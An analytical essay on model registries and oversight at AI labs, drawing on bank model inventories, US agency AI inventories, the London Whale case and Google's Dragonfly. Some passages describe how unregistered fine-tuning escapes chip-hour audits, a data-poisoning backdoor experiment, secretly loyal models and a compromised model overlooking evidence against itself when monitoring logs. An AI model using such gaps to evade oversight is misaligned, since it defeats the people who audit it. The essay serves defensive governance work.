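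Anthropic runs a log of this kind for another purpose. Its *Access Transparency* describes how eligible business customers can get a record of each time an Anthropic employee views their prompts or the model's responses. A beta feature lets customers check on their own computers that the log includes a particular event and that newer versions only add to older ones. Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, so a customer can check one event among a million with about 20 hashes.

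A view appears in the log only if Anthropic's internal tools report it. The company says it has equipped every tool that can reach this content to report views, but its customers cannot check that with the log alone. A model registry has the same weakness, but an overseer can check records of computing use for training runs missing from the registry.

### The chip-hour check

Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. An auditor can use purchase records, cloud invoices and data-centre records to count a lab's chips and calculate the available chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip for one hour). The auditor then subtracts the chip-hours used by registered jobs, which include serving models to users as well as training them. The figures below are for an imaginary lab over a 30-day month.

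| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available computing | 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 million chip-hours |
| Registered jobs | 97% of the total | 69.84 million chip-hours |
| Unexplained remainder | 3% of the total | 2.16 million chip-hours |
| Most training it could hold | 2.16 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second | about 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |

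The last row assumes that every unexplained chip was training a model at a good working speed. In practice, many would be broken, under maintenance or idle between jobs. Electricity readings can help identify these, because a chip draws much more power when training than when idle.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the remainder would be enough for about a seventh of that run. It is about 3% of the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold for a frontier model under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025). Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in its *Advanced AI Framework*, and the remainder is nearly a third of that.

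The imaginary lab's entire cluster could perform just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the month. Training a new model that reached California's threshold in that time would therefore occupy almost every chip, which an auditor could hardly miss. The same check would be much weaker in a lab with a million chips, because 3% of its capacity could perform 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. As labs add chips, they have to explain a larger percentage of their computing to keep the check equally sensitive.

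Forethought wants labs to share reports on their computing use, which would give an auditor some of the figures for this check. The auditor should still get the total number of chips from someone other than the staff who maintain the registry. If the same people supply both numbers, a match between the numbers proves little.

### Changes too small for the chip-hour check

Fine-tuning an existing model can take very little computing power. A two-day job on 64 chips uses 3,072 chip-hours, about 0.14% of the imaginary lab's unexplained remainder, so no auditor would notice it in the monthly totals.

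A training job too small for the chip-hour check to detect can still matter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. California's definition of a frontier model also counts the original training run, so a copy of a frontier model with two days of extra training is legally a frontier model, even though the check would miss the extra training.

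Labs have to catch these changes by controlling access to weights and reviewing what staff do with them. A lab could configure its servers to load only weights whose hash is in the registry. Someone could still create an unregistered variant, but would have to register it before running it on those servers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar check before public release, with independent verification that the model matches an authorised checkpoint. Extending that check to internal use would cover the four teams' secretly loyal coding assistant, but would only force someone to register it.

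A lab could also stop most staff from handling the weights directly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* page listed a possible trial in which researchers would interact with models only through APIs, including for research and training. APIs are controlled software interfaces that can log each request. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other security projects to start with.

Forethought suggests that several people should review all the code used to develop a model, and that labs should log their internal use of AI and look for attempts to insert secret loyalties. But it acknowledges that technical staff fine-tune models all the time, that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks the original rules, and that nobody yet has a robust defence against this.

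Reviews can also lapse when they find nothing. Anthropic had been checking a representative sample of its later-stage training data against Claude's Constitution, its public statement of the principles Claude should follow. In October 2026 it reported that it no longer did this routinely, because the checks had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching. A recent repeat again flagged nothing. Ending the routine checks may be a sensible use of staff time if the other reviews are thorough. A lab deciding whether to drop such a check should also consider that it may deter people from tampering with the data.

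### Cost to researchers and storage

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which keep companies from adopting them. Forethought raises the same problem and argues that it also affects how long a safeguard lasts. An executive who wants to remove a control has a better excuse if it is slow and unpopular than if it barely hinders researchers.

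The most useful parts of a registry should take up little of researchers' time, because software can record the job, hashes and parent weights without their help. Controls on loading weights are more of a burden, especially for a researcher who tries dozens of small variants a day. A lab could reduce the delay by approving routine experiments automatically and requiring human approval only when someone wants to give a model new tools or use it outside the experiment.

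There are few good measurements of these burdens. Anthropic has been running workloads in prototype high-security environments to see how much the environments reduce productivity, but its October 2026 update gives no figures.

The storage needed depends on what the lab keeps. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving a snapshot at every training step, including the weights before and after the update, the data batch, the random seeds and other details, but they expect this to create major bottlenecks. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up two terabytes. Saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, while the hashes of all those files would take 3.2 megabytes.

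A hash lets a lab recognise a deleted checkpoint if a copy turns up later, but the lab can't rebuild the checkpoint from it. A reasonable compromise is to hash every checkpoint and keep the full files for a smaller selection, including any checkpoint that someone has used outside its training run.

### Administrators who control the log

All of this software has administrators, and executives can often overrule them. If the people who run the scheduler also run the log and hold its signing keys, an overseer has to trust them almost completely. The lab can give these jobs to different teams, in line with Forethought's advice on separation of duties. It can also appoint outsiders, whom the chief executive can't replace, to hold the latest hash. If they expect a new hash every hour, they will notice when one doesn't arrive.

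A chief executive could still order staff to shut the whole system down. Forethought concedes that a determined leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks that most people who would abuse AI are opportunists who would act if they found an easy opening, which a safeguard can prevent. This is a guess about human behaviour, unsupported by any cases. It seems plausible for someone tempted to leave an embarrassing model off the list, but it is less reassuring about someone who has planned a deception for months and has the authority to dismiss anyone who objects.

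### Protecting the registry from thieves

A thief who obtained a complete registry would learn which of the lab's models are strongest, which versions lack safeguards, which staff have access and, if the registry included storage locations, which machines to attack. Some of this information already exists in separate team records, but a thief would have to find them and piece them together.

The lab can reduce the danger by keeping storage locations in a separate system and showing different fields to different readers. For example, it could divide access as follows.

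| Reader | Fields shown | Fields hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Full entries in their own compartment | Everything about parent weights from other compartments except an identification number |
| Infrastructure staff | Job numbers, chips, hours and file locations | Purpose, test results and details of safeguards |
| Board member | Entries for the most capable models, the number of other entries and the unexplained chip-hours | File locations and most staff names |
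| Outside holder of the log | The latest hash and the time it arrived | All the entries |
| Cross-compartment overseer | Every field except file locations, which the overseer requests for one entry at a time | Nothing permanently |

The identification numbers let the lab keep lineage links across compartments. An engineer can see that a model has a secret parent without learning what the parent does, while the overseer can follow the link. The lab should also log what the overseer reads, so that someone can notice if the overseer starts copying the whole registry.

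To prove one fact to an outsider without revealing the rest of an entry, the lab can hash each field separately before it puts the entry into the log. If a regulator later asks whether safeguards were on, the lab reveals that field and the regulator checks its hash against the log. The software has to add a long random number to short fields before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could hash "on" and "off" and see which one matches.

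The lab's leaders could hide too much of the registry, so the auditors Forethought proposes would have to check the redactions. California has a weaker rule for the safety documents that developers publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A lab could adopt the same rule for its registry.

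Anthropic's log of employee access to customer data shows the customer which team looked and why, but never the employee's name. That is enough for a customer to complain, but an overseer investigating an insider would need the name.

### Published plans for such records

Anthropic has published a plan for part of this system. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, includes a goal of "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027, the same target date as in the May 2026 version. AI systems would search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The public summary of the goal doesn't define "critical" or mention keeping copies of the records outside the company or comparing them with computing use.

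Using AI to read the records makes sense given their size, but a compromised model could overlook evidence against itself or a closely related model. A lab with good lineage records could at least assign the reading to a model from a different lineage.

Anthropic has made more progress on tying a model's outputs to its weights, with a prototype on its live service that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company said it built the prototype because sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training. While building it, Anthropic also began to sign all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that pass into and out of its models, and this has already caught one rare, harmless fault. An overseer could use a check like the prototype's to confirm that the model answering is the registered one.

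OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints can protect only files that the company has already identified as Astra's.

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's Code of Practice calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location where a developer stores the weights of unreleased models. The European Commission says that the code's security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A list of locations would help an overseer find copies missing from the model registry. It would also help a thief more than any other record, which is a good reason to store it separately.

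## Model inventories at banks and AI inventories at US agencies

US regulators have told banks since 2011 to list all their models, and most federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. A bank's models are mostly statistical formulas for pricing loans or estimating losses, and are far simpler than a frontier lab's. But the people who fill in these lists have reasons to leave things out that are similar to those of lab staff, and both kinds of list have existed long enough for problems to appear.

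### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The founding document is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition included methods whose inputs were entirely expert opinion, as long as their output was quantitative. The regulators wanted banks to control model risk, the harm that follows when a bank acts on a faulty model or misuses a sound one.

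The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted the same text in 2017 for most banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) sets out what the inventory should hold. It covers models in use, models under development for use and models recently retired. Each business line may keep its own list, but one named party has to maintain a list for the whole firm. An entry gives:

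- the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions
- its inputs, including other models that feed it, and its outputs
- whether it works properly, when someone last updated it, and any exceptions to policy
- who developed and validated it, when validation took place or is due, and how long the model should stay valid

The guidance also treats "any variation of a model that warrants a separate validation" as a separate model, with its own entry cross-referenced to related models. If an AI lab adopted this rule, a version of a model without safeguards would need its own entry because it needs its own safety tests. But someone could avoid adding an entry by arguing that the old tests still apply.

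Validation means checking that a model does what the bank needs it to do. Validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and they should have no stake in the result. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence inside the bank. Banks should review each model at least once a year, and control staff should have the authority to restrict its use.

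The inventory still depends on model owners on the business side, who have to report new or changed models. Internal auditors then assess whether the list is accurate and complete. They can easily check an entry against the model it describes, but finding a model that nobody entered is harder, and the guidance prescribes no method for doing so.

### The American retreat and the British rules

On 17 April 2026 the three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is shorter and much softer. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and remains in force.

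| | US, 2011 to 2026 | US, since April 2026 | UK, since May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks generally, in proportion to their use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets | Those allowed to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
| What counts as a model | Methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones; excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules | Output may also be qualitative; complex fixed rules may need similar controls |
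| Models to list | In use, in development, recently retired | In use or in development | In use, in development, decommissioned |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance | Covered if it meets the definition |

The new US guidance calls a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice", whereas the old guidance said that banks should maintain one. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-changing, and that regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Until regulators add guidance on these systems, a bank could run an AI agent in an important business line, leave it off the model inventory and still be following the guidance.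 The Federal Reserve does expect the bank to decide, through its own risk management, which controls such a system needs.

Dropping retired models from the inventory matters little at a bank, because an old pricing formula is rarely dangerous by itself. Doing the same at an AI lab would leave out shelved models whose weights still exist.

The Prudential Regulation Authority keeps decommissioned models on the list partly because knowing why a model was dropped may help improve its successor. Its rules are also stricter in other ways. The inventory should compare each model's intended use with its actual use. A named owner is accountable for keeping the entry accurate and up to date, and a senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement. Banks sort models into tiers by importance and complexity, and someone independent should reassess each model's tier during validation. Independent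 reassessment would also suit a lab that sorts its registry into tiers.

The UK moved in the opposite direction a day before the American change. From 16 April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) had the banks covered by SS1/23 also assess their stress-test models against that statement. A stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a severe downturn.

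None of these documents measures how complete the banks' lists are. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, published an opinion post, *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, warning that a bank might have thousands of unlisted models, some of them inside products bought from vendors. The post gives no count, but the warning is plausible because a buyer may not know that a piece of software contains a model.

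### The London Whale's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase is the best-documented example of how little approval can mean. Its Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion in excess deposits. The office's London traders built up a position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The position was large enough to move world markets, which earned one trader the nickname "the London Whale", and it lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) drew on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013.

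The model at issue calculated value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. At JPMorgan, a VaR of $100 million meant that the portfolio should lose more than that on only about five days in 100. The bank set limits on VaR, so a model that produced lower figures let traders hold larger positions.

In January 2012 the office's trading breached a VaR limit. Managers raised the limit temporarily while staff sought approval for a new model they had been developing. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings, says the new model halved the risk estimate overnight. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office then used the lower figures to take on more risk, and nobody lowered the limit.

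The man who built the model reported to a trader. On 23 January, while the bank's reviewers were still examining the model, the trader emailed him to keep up the pressure to get the review finished. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes this from the task force's report, along with a description of the model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and required someone to copy figures by hand from one to the next. SR 11-7, which had been in force for nine months, specifically warned that spreadsheets and other user-built tools were "particularly prone to model risk".

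Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) says that a wrong formula in one of the spreadsheets lowered the VaR. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 2 and the average is 5, so the correct answer is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every movement the formula calculated and made the market look less volatile than it was.

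The choice of model made a large difference to the published figures. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reports that JPMorgan first put the office's average VaR for the first quarter of 2012 at $67 million, then revised it to $129 million in May. The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion at the same time. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank's quarterly report still stated that its disclosure controls had been effective at the end of the quarter.

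An inventory entry for this model could have been accurate in every field, including its owner, purpose, reviewer and approval date. The word "spreadsheets" might have made a careful reader pause. But the entry wouldn't have shown the faulty formula, the trader's email, or the breach that made a lower figure so convenient. Investigators found those by opening the files and reading the messages.

The most useful extra field would have recorded which model this one replaced and how much the result changed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers measured risk. Similarly, if an AI lab's model fails a safety test and the lab then adopts a different test that the model passes, an oversight officer should examine the new test before relying on the result. The timing justifies this check but doesn't prove anything by itself,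 because there may be a good technical reason for the change, as JPMorgan's staff presumably thought there was for theirs.

A record of replaced models would also have helped later, because a list of models currently in use would show only the latest. By 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for this portfolio since January 2012, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

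A correct VaR figure probably would not have saved the bank, though, because it had other warnings and did not act on them in time. A second risk model indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual total, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey. The portfolio also broke several other limits. Staff routinely reported these breaches to managers, risk personnel and traders, who mostly ignored them or raised the limit, according to the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Many people knew about the warnings, but none of them had both the authority and the inclination to stop the trading in time, and a better inventory can't fix that.

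### Federal agencies' AI inventories

US agencies list uses of AI rather than models. A 2020 executive order required them to prepare an inventory each year and publish what they could, and Congress imposed a similar duty in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, tells agencies what to include. Its April 2025 memorandum kept the yearly inventory.

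The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the early inventories in a December 2023 report. It looked at 23 large agencies, excluding the Defense Department, and compared their entries with the information the instructions required. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three reported none. Only five of the twenty gave complete information for every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as not listing a project's stage. Two inventories included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

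GAO's count is better evidence than anything available on the banks, because GAO is an outside auditor. But its comparison mainly tested what agencies had written down, so an agency that completed every field for ten uses and omitted an eleventh could look better than one that listed all eleven carelessly.

The lists also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 GAO reported that the AI uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their generative AI uses from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting. OMB's combined 2024 inventory first appeared in December of that year with more than 1,700 uses and grew to over 2,100 within weeks as agencies sent in more entries.

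The 2020 order did not require agencies to inventory AI in defense and national security systems, AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, or AI research and development. Agencies could also withhold classified or sensitive uses from publication. These exemptions are understandable for a public list, but they leave out some of the most consequential uses.

### Which failures an AI lab would share

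Banks rely on owners to report their own models, and this is the failure a lab can come closest to avoiding. A bank analyst can build an important model on a laptop in an afternoon without anyone else knowing. At a lab, the scheduler that assigns chips to a large training run can create the registry entry automatically. An agency that buys a product containing AI has no comparable point through which all its AI must pass.

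The lab would still rely on staff to report a job's purpose and small changes such as a new prompt, which are more like the analyst's spreadsheet than a big training run. For these reports, it should avoid JPMorgan's arrangement, in which the person who built the tool for measuring risk worked for someone with an interest in a low result.

A yearly inventory like the ones agencies compile would be nearly useless to a lab, which can train a model, use it heavily and shelve it before the next inventory. The yearly review that SR 11-7 recommended would also be too slow, so a lab would do better to require a new review whenever the software records a significant change to a model or its tools.

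AI labs would face almost the same disputes over definitions. Bank regulators recently narrowed their definition of a model by adding the word "complex" and excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic, which gives banks grounds to leave things off their inventories. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory. But someone could argue that one of the model's spreadsheets only did arithmetic, and the faulty formula was arithmetic. A lab should need its oversight officer's agreement to narrow the definition.

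Exemptions are the most dangerous feature of these inventories for a lab to copy. The agencies' exemption for research and development would cover nearly everything a lab does before releasing a model, and an exemption for sensitive work would cover the secret projects that an overseer most needs to see. Federal agencies need such exemptions partly because their inventories are public. A lab can instead restrict who reads each entry in an internal registry, so even its most secret project can have an entry.

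## Google's Project Dragonfly and its excluded privacy reviewers

Google's managers withheld information about Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine for China, from the privacy and security staff who had to review it, according to people who worked on the project. This was more deliberate than what usually happens at banks and agencies, which mostly lose track of models because owners forget to report them or rely on a convenient definition of "model".

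Most of what the public knows about this comes from Ryan Gallagher's reporting for The Intercept, an investigative news site. The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018 and published its two main reports about the reviewers on 29 November and 17 December. Gallagher's only named source was the engineer Yonatan Zunger.

### The plan and the secrecy around it

Google ran a censored search service in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over censorship and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, a few executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing a return in 2016. In early 2017, engineers started on a prototype phone app that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", link each search to the user's phone number,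 and track the user's location.

At a meeting in February 2017, executives told staff that the system would depend on a Chinese partner company with data centres, probably in Beijing or Shanghai. The Chinese government could then easily obtain people's search records. Zunger, who had worked at Google for 14 years, says he warned the managers that users might face interrogation or detention for looking up banned information.

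Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, ran the project. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) estimates that only about 300 of the company's 88,000 employees worked on it. Zunger says the teams could communicate only through Beaumont's team, even about technical matters. Google's other confidential projects usually allowed open discussion among the people working on them, so Zunger took the restrictions as a way to prevent objections. The restrictions also meant that only Beaumont's team had a full view of the project.

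Even Google's most senior people may not have had that view. Managers told Dragonfly staff not to discuss the project directly with Pichai, the legal chief Kent Walker or the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Brin had pushed for Google's 2010 withdrawal from China, and told employees in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly before the press reports. Beaumont had told staff that Brin wanted Google to return to China, but two of them suspected Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them. In December, Gallagher still couldn't establish how much the directors other than Pichai had known.

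### What Google's review process required

Google's policy required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product before launch. Google had also reached a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, after a complaint about how Google handled personal data when it launched Buzz, a social network. The settlement order required Google to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks in the development of new and existing products (FTC, 2011). The FTC (2011) wrote in reply to a member of the public that the order covered all of Google's products and services.

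Google also had to hire independent auditors to assess its privacy practices every two years for 20 years, according to the FTC. The accounting firm EY (2022) assessed Google's privacy programme for 2016 to 2018, and its report has a section on the privacy review of product launches.

The requirement that reviewers approve a launch was a strong mandate on paper, but it didn't entitle them to attend meetings while a product was being developed, and managers can make the most important decisions long before launch. One example is the choice of a Chinese partner to hold the data, since the app's software and business agreements would depend on it. An outside auditor who comes every two years is in an even worse position. Dragonfly's engineers worked in secret for about 18 months, so the whole effort could have fallen between two audits. Even during an audit, EY could have asked about the project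 only if someone at Google had mentioned it.

### Zunger's review

In January 2017, Google assigned Zunger to write Dragonfly's privacy review. He says Beaumont opposed the work from the start, wanted the review to be a formality and didn't think the privacy, security and legal teams should question his decisions.

At one meeting, the reviewers said they would check whether the system was secure against hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether the design might lead users to reveal information about themselves by accident. These are ordinary questions for a privacy review. According to Zunger, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

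The six to eight privacy and security staff on the project carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would have to operate in China as part of the government's system of policing and surveillance. In Europe or North America, the company could fight a government request in court, refuse to build a surveillance system or tell users what was happening to their data, but they wrote that this would be difficult or impossible in China.

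Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was postponed several times before it took place in late June 2017. Nobody told Zunger or the members of the security team, so they weren't there. He believes this was deliberate. By then he had already decided to take a job at a start-up, though he says he would probably have resigned over Dragonfly otherwise. He doesn't know what happened to the report after he left.

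Other precautions made the reviewers' work harder. Leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings, two sources said. A reviewer who missed one of these meetings had no minutes to read and no record to show that anyone had raised the risk to users. Three sources said managers threatened to fire some staff if they broke the confidentiality rules. Those rules forbade talking to colleagues outside Dragonfly, so an engineer with doubts could not safely take them to a privacy specialist whom managers hadn't told about the project.

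### The 265.com data

The second dispute concerned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. Visitors could type searches into the site, and Google seems to have stored them before the site passed them on to Baidu, China's largest search engine. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, Dragonfly's engineers obtained large sets of these searches, and at least one engineer got a key to a software interface for extracting them.

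The engineers used the queries, which were real searches by people in China, to build the censorship system. They looked at which websites Google would show for them, then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether China's national firewall blocked each site. From this they compiled a list of thousands of banned websites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, and programmed Dragonfly to remove them from its results.

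Google's rules tightly restrict the analysis of people's searches and call for privacy staff to review it. The privacy team didn't know about this use of the data until The Intercept reported it in mid-August 2018. The team then confronted the executives in charge of Dragonfly, and after several discussions Google told the engineers to stop using the data.

The Dragonfly team instead had to use Chinese-language searches from people in countries such as Malaysia and the United States. Those people search for different things, which made it nearly impossible to fine-tune results for users in China. Google moved several groups of engineers to projects for other countries, including India, Russia and Brazil. Two sources said the dispute had effectively ended work on Dragonfly.

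### How well the accounts hold up

The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Named insider | Anonymous sources | Reply from Google or its managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaumont resisted the privacy review | Zunger | Three current employees | Two managers denied any sidelining |
| Nobody told the reviewers about the June 2017 meeting | Zunger | None cited for this meeting, though three say managers shut reviewers out of key meetings | No specific reply |
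| Leaders avoided written notes | None | Two | No specific reply |
| Managers threatened staff with dismissal | None | Three | No specific reply |
| The privacy team learned about the 265.com data from the press | None | One | Google would neither confirm nor deny the report |
| Losing the data effectively ended the work | None | Two | Google would neither confirm nor deny the report |

Some of the anonymous sources in the December report may be the same people as in November, so the two counts can't be added together. The account of the first dispute is fairly solid, because a named participant described events he took part in and three colleagues supported his account. The account of the second dispute comes entirely from unnamed people.

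In its reply to the November report, Google (2018) called Dragonfly exploratory, said it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, and promised that no product would launch without a full, final privacy review, a stage the project had never reached. Most of this is consistent with Zunger's account, since Google did consult him. But the company also said that it never short-circuits the review process, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the reviewers from the meeting where he was to present their findings.

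Caesar Sengupta, a Google vice president, wrote on Twitter that there was "no sidelining of privacy and security" and praised Beaumont's integrity. Gallagher notes that Sengupta mentioned working on Dragonfly but not that he had helped lead it. A denial from Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy at Google, deserves more weight because her own staff were supposedly the ones shut out. She wrote that she had a positive experience working on Dragonfly and saw no sidelining, according to MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Zunger left in 2017, so Adkins may have been describing a later period, or managers may have treated them differently.

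Ross LaJeunesse, once Google's head of international relations, later gave a similar account of the company's leaders. He claimed that executives were set on entering China with a censored search engine and pushed him out after he promoted human rights, according to The Verge's *Former Google human rights chief says he was ‘sidelined’*. His account supports the view that Google's leaders were determined, but it isn't evidence about the privacy review.

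Pichai testified to the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December 2018. He called Dragonfly an internal effort and said that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China, but would not rule it out for the future. He said that over 100 people had worked on it at one point. The Intercept (2018) pointed out that in July the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told staff to aim for a launch between January and April 2019. It argued that Pichai's statement could be true only if Google had since slowed the project down. Six days later The Intercept reported that this was roughly what had happened. Pichai's answer may therefore have been accurate in December, but it gave little indication that staff had been preparing for a launch five months earlier.

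### Whether a complete project list would have helped

In the first dispute, the reviewers lacked authority rather than information. A list of projects would not have helped Zunger in 2017, since he already knew about Dragonfly and Google had assigned him to review it. He needed a guaranteed place at the meeting, or a way to send his report to Pichai and the board without going through Beaumont.

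Nobody had to tell privacy staff outside the project that it existed. Even Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, seemed poorly informed. He confirmed to a Senate committee in September 2018 that the project existed and said he understood that a launch was not close, according to Firstpost. But he also said he was "not clear on the contours" of what the project included. He may have been avoiding the question, but if he meant it, the person responsible for privacy across the company didn't know the scope of a sensitive project eight weeks after it had appeared in the news. Reviewers with stronger mandates have also been excluded from sensitive projects. The inspector general of the National Security Agency, for example, was at first kept out of a secret surveillance programme begun in 2001.

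A list could have helped the board more. If the directors had received one in 2017 with an honest entry for Dragonfly, Brin could have objected a year earlier, when Google had invested less in the project. But Beaumont's team would probably have written the entry, and a description such as "Research on Chinese-language search" would have been true without worrying anyone.

The list also wouldn't have revealed the use of 265.com, because the site was a data source inside a project that some privacy staff already knew about. An overseer would have needed a record of the data each project used. The engineers had to obtain a key to extract the searches, so Google could have set its software to issue one only after the privacy team agreed. An AI lab can do the same with sensitive training data.

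Google employees found parts of Dragonfly themselves. In an essay for The Intercept (2018), the former Google research scientist Jack Poulson describes how staff searched the company's source code, most of which any engineer could read. They found a blacklist that included "human rights", code that displayed air-quality data only from an unnamed source in Beijing, and the link between searches and phone numbers. Managers had hidden much of the project but had missed these pieces. The files had been accessible before August, but staff seem to have looked only after they learned from the news what to look for.

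Employees looked again after the project had reportedly ended. They counted about 500 changes to Dragonfly's code in December 2018 and another 400 in January, and saw that the budget still grouped about 100 workers under the project, according to The Verge. Google called the suggestion that work was continuing "wholly inaccurate speculation", TechSpot reports. The employees may have been wrong, because engineers also change code when they shut a project down. They had no right to demand an explanation, so they could only guess. An officer with access to the project could have read the changes and asked the engineers who made them. Code and budget records, like computing records at an AI lab, are useful for such a check because people keep them for other purposes, and a manager who wants to hide a project has to remember all of them.

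### What ended Dragonfly

The reviewers' objections in 2017 had no visible effect for more than a year. In July 2018 Gomes was telling engineers to have the search engine ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". When the privacy team objected to the 265.com data that autumn, the company gave way within a few months. The first complaint was a warning about the future and the second concerned a breach of Google's existing rules, but the biggest change between them was that Dragonfly had become public.

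By the time of the December report, fourteen human rights groups had condemned the project, a bipartisan group of senators had called it deeply troubling, and Vice President Mike Pence had demanded that Google end it. About 1,000 employees had signed a letter asking for more openness. Morris (2018) reported in *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* that 36 of them signed a new letter on 27 November calling for Google to drop the project. Two days later it had more than 300 signatures, and an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, had raised the idea of a strike. She offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to a support fund and said that colleagues gave that much in three hours.

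Two of The Intercept's sources said that losing the 265.com data had effectively stopped work on Dragonfly, and two said that the leaks and the backlash seemed to have forced executives to shelve it. Both explanations can be right, because the privacy team had the standing to demand that Google cut off the data, which outside protesters could not do, but the team learned about the data from a leak. Two other accounts of the project's end do not mention the reviewers. Harding (2019), in *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, credits employees and public opinion, and AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits staff, activists and the Senate hearings.

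The press and the staff protest therefore deserve most of the credit for ending Dragonfly, though the privacy team probably brought the end sooner. The reviewers also gave the protesters some of their best material. More than 60 human rights groups wrote to Pichai on the day he testified, and their letter, which Citizen Lab published as *Open Letter*, quoted the 2017 finding about policing and surveillance. The finding had taken almost a year and a half to reach them, and it did so because a former employee was willing to give his name.

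Dragonfly might have stalled anyway. Managers had told staff that the main obstacle to launch was the trade war between the United States and China, which was delaying the approval Google needed from Beijing. If a trade deal had come first, the app could have been close to launch before most of the company had heard of it. One source said Beaumont wanted most employees to find out that late.

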